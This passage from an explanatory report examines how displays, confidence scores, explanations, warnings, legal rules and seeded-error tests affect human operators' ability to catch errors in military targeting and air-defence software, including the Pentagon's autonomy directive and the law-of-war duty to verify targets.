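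## What displays, warnings and explanations let an operator see

A better display could help with some of the failures that training has not covered, because it can show operators a relevant fact they would not have looked for. But each kind of information exposes only certain errors, and in several recent experiments, people who saw more of an AI's reasoning also accepted more of its wrong answers.

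### Modes, faults and old records

The simplest display shows the current mode and what the next command will do in it. Hawley and colleagues recommend clear feedback on the consequences of every control action, such as the "Are you sure?" prompt in commercial software. That prompt would probably not have helped the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003, because he was sure that he was only preparing to fire. A message that the launchers would fire at a particular track as soon as they were ready would have corrected that mistake, but it would not have shown him that the track was false.

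A display can also show how well sensors and links are working. On the *Gettysburg*, a count of recent IFF failures next to each unidentified track would have shown the operators how little a missing reply meant, though not whose aircraft it was.

Health displays show only the faults that designers thought to test for. At Dhahran, no component of the Patriot system had broken, so every status light could have been green. Hawley and colleagues cite Bainbridge's warning that an automatic system can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is too late to act. She wanted such systems to signal clearly when they were drifting towards failure. Patriot could have done this simply by displaying the hours since its last restart next to a limit of 20.

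The useful facts about a database record are its age and source. Its age requires at least two dates, that of the last review and that of the newest image behind the label, because a record reviewed last month may rest on a photograph from 2013. At Minab, the review date might have reassured people even though the image date could have worried them. Naming the source also helps staff notice when two reports come from the same original. Age is only a rough guide to accuracy, since a 40-year-old record of a bridge may still be correct and a label an analyst gave a building this morning may be wrong.

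Software can also display the alternatives it rejected. If a track matches "anti-radiation missile" only slightly better than "aircraft", an operator who sees both scores knows the two matches were close. This doesn't help if the right answer is missing from the list. For example, a list of aircraft and missile types has no entry for a false track, one that doesn't correspond to a real object.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested ways of presenting an AI's answers to picture puzzles. People who saw a list of the AI's probabilities for every possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for people who saw a written explanation. With 20 people in each group, the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

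The researchers then calculated the results if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent because the program would have accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent.

### Confidence scores

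A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 outputs marked 90 per cent confident, about 90 should be right. The score can't show which of them are wrong, but it can help staff decide which outputs to check, since 100 outputs marked 60 per cent should contain about 40 errors.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that calibration often breaks when a detection model meets a new kind of scene. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the score was accurate in testing. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 vehicles that it labels with 90 per cent confidence:

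| Terrain | Vehicles | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 900 | 837 | 93% |
| Forest | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The confidence score is calibrated only on average across conditions. When a unit moves into the forest, the screen will still show labels with 90 per cent confidence, but more than a third of those labels will be wrong.

Developers can reduce this problem but have not removed it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from new places, populations or equipment. Models built on a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar images often made it worse on familiar ones. None of the tasks was military,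 but a commander who does not know where the next deployment will be faces the same trade-off.

A confidence score covers only the step that produced it. A detection model could correctly identify a two-storey building in an image with 99 per cent confidence while the database is wrong about who uses the building.

People can learn to adjust for a badly calibrated confidence score if they find out whether the AI was right each time. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right, and were told the result immediately. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten of 50. When the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high confidence, 44 per cent of participants failed to adapt. A Patriot operator gets no such feedback when a wrongly labelled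 aircraft flies away, and a targeting analyst may wait months for it.

The evidence on how people use scores without this practice is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displayed confidence helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that it only weakly predicted whether people changed their answer.

General assurances about testing are less useful than a score for the case at hand. Kahn and colleagues found that their cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested. They see this as a sign of good judgment, and outside a laboratory it would be, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

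### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation could help an operator find the weak step in the software's reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it counts responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical specifications, or both. Those who saw both made the right decision in 66.9 per cent of cases, against 61.8 per cent for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice, against 43.8 per cent. They did better overall because they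 agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right.

The separate verdicts did the most harm when they agreed. Participants then rejected 25 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent when the same verdicts were hidden. Disagreement between the verdicts made no difference to what people did. Both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. People nevertheless seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation. A targeting platform could create the same impression by displaying a database label next to a summary that a language model wrote from that label.

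Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Explanations that argued for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against it helped people reject slightly more wrong answers. Each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers in total, and the improvement was six or seven more rejections.

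Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit in an experiment with 80 people and questions from the American law school admission test. The table includes their results for explanations written by the AI. The percentages for Palod and colleagues are calculated from their published accuracy figures.

| Task and type of explanation | Correct advice accepted, without and with explanation | Wrong advice caught, without and with explanation |
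|---|---|---|
| Car prices, reasons for the verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 70%, 75% | 40%, 38% |
| Science problems, arguments for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 61%, 75% | 47%, 42% |
| Science problems, arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 61%, 68% | 47%, 53% |
| Verbal reasoning, reasons for the answer (Cohen and colleagues) | 63%, 89% | 28%, 48% |

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. In a verbal reasoning question, all the facts are on the page, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. The explanations of car prices described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

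Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved picture puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and stayed at about that level when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

An explanation for a weapons operator should point to something the operator can check quickly. "Descending at 300 knots towards the carrier" is useful because the crew can compare it with the radar and the flight schedule. "Located within a naval compound" would have been a clear and convincing reason to strike the Minab school, but an analyst could have checked it only against a source outside the database.

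### Novices and experts

Experts are somewhat better at resisting wrong advice, but they also reject good advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Two found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

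*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that professors accepted an AI's advice in 66 per cent of the cases where it contradicted their first diagnosis, and junior residents in 80 per cent. But the professors reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the advice.

Knowledge of AI, a different kind of expertise, seems to offer less protection. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. Among those without AI experience, text explanations misled people most often, in 73 per cent of cases. Among those with experience, bar charts did so most often, in 59 per cent. The few clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues found on this question reported that knowledge of AI either had no effect on performance or made it worse.

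Someone with ten years' experience of satellite imagery and a six-hour Maven course is an expert in imagery but a novice with the software. If the medical results carry over, which nobody has tested, experience with imagery would help more than experience with the software in catching a mislabelled building. A new operator with neither is most likely to believe a fluent written explanation.

### Why people dismiss warnings

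Most of the figures on ignored warnings come from hospitals and computer security. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted. A later review judged 92 per cent of them insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. A doctor who dismissed all 48 would have been right about 44 times, saved time and probably heard no complaint. Under these conditions, doctors soon get into the habit of dismissing alerts, including the important ones.

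A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that listens for hazards a driver can't see. The developers set it to accept false alarms in at most 1 per cent of short stretches of sound, and it still produced the equivalent of 58 false alarms an hour. That figure comes from about six minutes of recording, so it is very rough. An air-defence system that repeatedly tests hundreds of tracks has the same problem.

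Staff may also have no time to respond to warnings. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings about old records before the Minab strike because they were in a hurry.

Dismissing a warning can be the right decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, read the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. An analyst who dismisses an age warning after looking at yesterday's photograph is also right to do so. A commander who counts only dismissals cannot distinguish that analyst from one who dismissed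 the warning without reading it.

Having operators record a reason for each warning they dismiss would help, and would give them some cause to hesitate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that hospitals have tried requiring a reason for dismissing the most serious alerts, but only in single-site studies.

Removing bad warnings may achieve more. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system and cut alerts by 75 per cent, and staff accepted more of those that remained. At another hospital, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of about 1,500 alert types accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so repairing a few types could remove many unhelpful warnings.

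### A warning, a pause or a second calculation

A forced pause makes a person think before continuing with a decision. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Examples from medicine and aviation include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", and staff sometimes have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which people followed bad advice less often when they had to consider why an AI might be wrong. The most effective measures were often the ones people found most frustrating.

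Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. A pause gives people time to think about the evidence they have, but it doesn't add any. A countdown that only disables the "approve" button would probably do even less, because the analyst can spend the time watching it instead of reviewing the evidence.

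A second calculation from independent data adds evidence. In artillery, another person can start from the observer's original message, and in targeting, an analyst can open a recent image without first seeing the database label. This takes much longer. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites hospital figures of 71 staff hours for 53,106 alerts, or about five seconds per alert. The other two times in the table are assumptions.

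| Check | Time per target | Time for 1,000 targets | Error it could catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | One that the software already tests for, such as an old record | One that no test covers |
| Forced pause with a question | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | A contradiction in the evidence on the screen | A false record that nothing on the screen contradicts |
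| Second calculation from independent data | 10 minutes | 167 hours | A false record or a wrong input | One that also appears in the second source |

A targeting staff could combine warnings with independent checks. If a warning flagged 100 of the 1,000 targets, checking those independently would take about 17 hours, but any bad record the warning missed would go unchecked.

Air defence crews have less time for this. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres during a 30-second pause. However, a computer can continuously compare one ship's tracks with another's and interrupt the crew only when the tracks differ. This mostly requires radios and software rather than the crew's time. An automatic comparison with the carrier's display might have stopped the *Gettysburg*'s launch.

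### Who can look inside the box

Developers and armed forces sometimes answer worries about opacity by pointing out that users can see the data. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes the alliance's version of Maven as a "day-to-day workbench" rather than a "black box". The description is fair for the article's subject, exercise planning, in which the software drafts a storyline and experienced planners read it and change what they don't like. They can judge a fictional attack from the text alone, but someone checking a real target also needs to know whether the text matches a building they can't see.

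A user who can open every record about a site may still not learn why the software ranked it above another, or which records a language model did not use. Hawley and colleagues report the view that operators trust automation less if it is a black box to them, and recommend designs whose logic users can follow. But greater trust is useful only if the software is reliable, and in the car-price experiment, the people who saw the most of the AI's workings caught the fewest errors.

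Inspection also takes time. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Checking ten of Maven's 179 or more sources for each target would leave less than a minute and a half per source, and no time to choose a weapon or estimate civilian harm. Central Command may have far more staff, but an army that replaces most of its analysts with the software cannot expect the rest to inspect everything the software used.

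The necessary knowledge is spread across several people. An imagery analyst can recognise a sports field but may not know how a data feed reaches the map, while a data engineer who can trace the feed may not recognise a naval headquarters. Palantir's staff know how the software works, but the company says it isn't responsible for the data in it. A new operator with six hours of training may be allowed to open all 179 sources but know how to interpret only a few.

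A small team with all these skills could inspect a random sample, for example by spending an hour on each of 50 targets from a list of 1,000. If 20 of the 1,000 were wrong, the sample would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Most of the errors would remain on the list, but a commander who learned of one before the strike would have a reason to delay strikes on the other targets.

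## Rules and tests for deciding that an operator is ready

A commander can test a sample of operators as well as check a sample of targets. An instructor hides known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the software's outputs and counts how many each operator catches. The Pentagon's main directive on these weapons does not require such a test. It requires the armed services to certify their operators' training, but lets them decide what an operator must be able to do.

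### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires each service to certify that its operators' training lets them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each service must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive it.

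These are sensible demands, and a service that took the second seriously would have told Patriot crews in 2003 how often the software misclassified aircraft. But the directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or deadline for requalifying, so a service could satisfy it with a week of difficult exercises, or perhaps with only a lecture and a signature.

Some autonomous weapons must pass a stricter review before the military fields them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the training and displays have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, two of the systems with the best-documented operator errors, probably qualify for the second exemption when they defend against missiles. The duty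 to certify operators still applies to exempt systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in an emergency.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it could have issued one with little publicity. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strictly the services certify anyone. Congress may also add rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers one attempt, and Just Security expects the annual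 defence bill to include substantive measures on military AI.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive applies only to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones already chosen, as long as the operator makes the selection. The directive therefore covers the target display inside a Patriot command post. Whether it covers Maven depends on whether Maven counts as part of a weapon system, a term defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary.

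CSIS argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software directing these weapons increasingly makes the important choices. Its analysts want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition alone might not have covered Maven before the Minab strike, because people approved the targets. The analysts also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would be more likely to include Maven. A smaller change would extend only the directive's training requirement to software that recommends targets.

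The directive leaves a different gap for artillery because it does not apply to unguided munitions. A howitzer probably falls outside it when firing ordinary shells but may fall inside it when firing guided ones. The directive's duty to teach the limits of the software would therefore depend on the type of shell, even though a soldier could enter the same wrong altitude in the same computer in either case. Other safety rules also govern artillery.

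A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI covers more kinds of software, but it is weaker. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memo's tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the software after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is too few to estimate how common these gaps are. The survey also did not measure operator training. But if nobody monitors the software after deployment, nobody will notice when its errors change and the training course needs updating.

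### Verifying targets under the law of war

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the Pentagon calls its software. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

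"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An air-defence crew with a minute to act may be able to query a track and make one radio call. A planner with three weeks can open a new satellite image, search for the site online and ask a colleague to look at both. The same duty therefore demands much more of the planner. The UN mission on Minab judged the US by that duty.

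If an army chose not to teach its operators a simple check, it would be a poor excuse to argue later that the check was not feasible because nobody on the shift knew how to do it. But the law does not require an operator to know everything, and a reasonable person can take every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong building.

Under the protocol, attackers must also presume, in case of doubt, that a place such as a school is not in military use. Seeing a sports field in the middle of a supposed naval base could give an analyst such doubt. The presumption would have had no effect at Minab, however, if everyone who handled the target was confident in the label.

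Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The June memorandum also keeps commanders accountable at every level. But a commander who approves a long list of targets depends mostly on the staff's checks, so has good reason to find out how many errors those checks usually catch.

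#### Legal reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I also requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's directive requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The reviewing lawyer can ask whether lawful use depends on a skilled operator, but approval of the weapon does not show that the crews who later operate it have that skill.

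Some reviews are also getting faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the defence secretary ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. A good argument for these rules is that enemy drones can kill soldiers who are waiting for approval of the weapon that would stop them. Under the memo, delivering a system also does not count as success until operators are trained to use it lawfully and safely. But ten days is hardly enough to organise a new trial with crews, so reviewers will usually rely on the tests already in the file.

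### What the Geneva meeting decided

On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. According to KPBS, the rules could be legally binding or optional.

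The decision set how long the talks will continue but left open whether a treaty will follow, how much control a person must have over a weapon, and what training that person needs. The United States had proposed five years of discussion on nonbinding guidelines, while the ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had unsuccessfully asked for negotiations on a rule book. The existing duty to verify targets still applies.

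Even a strict treaty might do little about target-selection platforms such as Maven. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human control, but a person approves Maven's recommended targets. A treaty that required human approval would still allow an officer to approve a thousand recommendations without looking closely at any of them.

### A warm body at the console

Hawley wrote in 2017 that American air defence systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used them. Officials confidently asserted that they met it, even when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

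Hawley added that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. If a Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode authorises every shot the software proposes, the system operates much as it would in automatic mode, with a short delay.

In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues defined positive human control as a decision to fire, or not to fire, that comes from conscious problem solving and not from automation bias. This is much better than requiring only that a person be present, but it is hard to observe. Suppose two operators each authorise a shot after ten seconds, one after comparing the track's height and speed with the label and the other after just waiting. As long as the software is right, their results are identical, so an inspector can tell them apart only by giving them a wrong output.

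The US government defended looser wording in a paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018, arguing that no single level of human judgment fits every weapon and situation. A destroyer's crew under attack by 20 missiles cannot pause over each one, whereas a planner can spend an hour on one building. A rule requiring a minute of human review would be dangerous on the ship and far too lax in the planning office. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that operators could be overwhelmed if they involve themselves too closely in the response to a massed missile attack.

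That argument is convincing against one detailed standard for all weapons, but much weaker against a separate standard for each weapon. The directive could require every service to write down which errors its operators must catch, how quickly and how often, and let people who know each system set the numbers.

Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system, and he suspects that people may not be able to supervise a complex one reliably. If he is right, most operators would fail a demanding test no matter how long they trained. An army would be better off learning this before fielding the weapon, while it could still change the design.

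### How the services judge readiness now

Completing a course is the easiest qualification to record and the least informative. Hawley and colleagues list vague performance standards among the "Training Demons" that spoil military instruction. They also distinguish a task from a competency, which is a set of skills that a person can use together, to a defined standard, under job conditions. A course can test every task without testing whether trainees can combine their skills under those conditions.

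Crew certification is closer to the actual job because crew members have to work together. But according to Hawley, Patriot training before the 2003 war concentrated on getting crews certified for the unit's rotation, and successful rote drills became the measure of readiness. A certified crew could probably do the drills, but a commander couldn't tell from the certificate what the crew would do with a false track. In 2017, Hawley thought the Army had only partly corrected this.

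In operational testing, soldiers use a weapon in realistic conditions before the military fields it widely. The Department of Defense makes its director of operational test and evaluation responsible for the standards, and requires testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour. This method is the most likely of the three to expose an operator's mistakes, as it did in the Patriot tests that departed from their script. But its main purpose is to judge the weapon. By the time a unit takes the weapon to war, the soldiers who took part in the test may have been replaced by others who have only a certificate.

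The recurring exams in Israeli Patriot units were stricter, since they could take an operator off alert duty. Retesting shows a commander how skilled operators are now, including any loss since the course. But a battery with just enough people for its shifts cannot easily lose an operator, so its commander will be tempted to keep the exam easy. How well such an exam measures an operator's ability to catch software errors depends on whether the exam includes any.

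### How many seeded errors a test needs

An operator who catches 90 per cent of the software's errors in the long run has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. Someone with a lower detection rate has an even smaller chance, so an examiner who sees an operator catch all 29 can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the operator's rate is at least 90 per cent. A test with 28 errors is slightly too short for that conclusion, because the chance of a perfect score rises to 5.2 per cent.

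To demonstrate any other detection rate p, the examiner needs the smallest number n for which pⁿ is no more than 0.05. The last two columns of the table assume that one output in ten is wrong and that the operator spends a minute on each:

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors, all caught | Total outputs in the test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 290 | 4.8 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 590 | 9.8 hours |
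| 99% | 299 | 2,990 | 49.8 hours |

The first test would take up most of the six-hour Maven course. The last would take longer than a normal working week, so a unit could hardly give it to every operator. An operator who caught 99 per cent of errors would still miss one in a hundred.

A perfect score is also a harsh requirement, because good operators will sometimes miss one. Somebody who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 out of 29. The examiner can allow a miss or two by adding more errors, and the confidence stays the same:

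| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a 90% detection rate | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

A longer test is fairer to the best operators but still fails most of those who detect 95 per cent of errors. If this is impractical, a unit could accept a lower standard or less confidence in the result, but it should make that decision openly before the exam. It should also limit retakes. Someone who detects 90 per cent of errors and takes the 29-error test five times, with new errors each time, has about a 21 per cent chance of passing at least once.

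Measuring a class's average detection rate takes much less time than measuring each soldier's. If each of 12 soldiers sees five errors and they catch all 60, the instructor can be 95 per cent confident that the class catches at least 95 per cent of errors on average. With one output in ten wrong, each soldier would need to examine 50 outputs, which takes less than an hour. The result would be useful for judging the course but would prove little about any individual, because catching five errors out of five only rules out a detection rate below about 55 per cent.

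### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic assumes that every seeded error is a separate trial with the same chance of detection. Twenty-nine wrong altitudes would mostly test whether the operator looks at one box on the screen. In the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against another, so a good score on altitudes is weak evidence that an operator will catch false tracks. To demonstrate 90 per cent detection for each of four kinds of error, an examiner would need 29 of each, or 116 in total. A mixed test with fewer errors can support a claim only about the average detection rate for that mixture.

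The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Instructors can draw on past accidents and on faults that units report, but they can't seed a mistake that nobody has thought of. If the exercise is easier than the job, the score will be too high. An Aegis operator may check every silent track when rested and aware of being tested, but not at the end of a long watch.

The examiner has to withhold feedback until the end of the test, because learning from the first missed error would change how the operator performs on the rest. The examiner also has to define in advance what counts as catching an error. Rejecting a friendly track after the missile has hit it does not count. In a crew, a junior operator who notices an error but cannot persuade whoever has firing authority has not prevented it, so the test should follow the warning through to the firing decision. Because this tests the whole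 crew, the unit may have to repeat it when an important member leaves.

Most of the outputs in the test must be correct, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. By the same arithmetic, if an operator accepts 59 out of 59 correct outputs, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the operator wrongly rejects no more than 5 per cent of correct outputs. The 290-output test includes 261 correct outputs, which is more than enough.

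One wrong output in ten is still far more than most operators see at work, and people who expect errors look harder for them. At a more realistic rate of one in 1,000, the smallest test would require 29,000 outputs. Units could instead hide a few seeded errors in ordinary work over several months, as airport X-ray systems add pictures of fake weapons to images of real bags. A targeting staff could do this at the planning stage, provided the software keeps every seeded target out of strike orders. Air-defence crews would have to take this kind of test in a simulator, because they might fire at a false missile shown on a live Patriot console.

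### When new software needs a new test

A test score applies to one operator using one version of the software, because an update can change the behaviour the operator has learned to expect, even if the screen looks the same.

The Department of Defense requires testing after a weapon's software changes, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. New operating states need extra tests, and some changes may require another operational test of the whole system. These provisions cover the weapon and do not specify when an operator who qualified on the old version must requalify.

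Software updates will probably come more often. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new Pentagon instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated process for building and delivering software. Automated tests can run thousands of old cases through a new version overnight, but they cannot show whether an operator will notice the cases that the new version gets wrong.

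Repeating a five-hour exam after every weekly update would take too much of operators' time. A unit could first run its test cases through the updated software, as a fire direction centre could with its practice missions. If only the colour of a menu has changed, a short notice is enough. If a default, a classification rule or a model has changed, operators need to be tested on new cases from that part of the software, and their old scores no longer count for that part. The safety staff who decide which changes require a new test should include someone who has worked at the console, because a change that looks minor in the code may remove the one clue an operator relied on.
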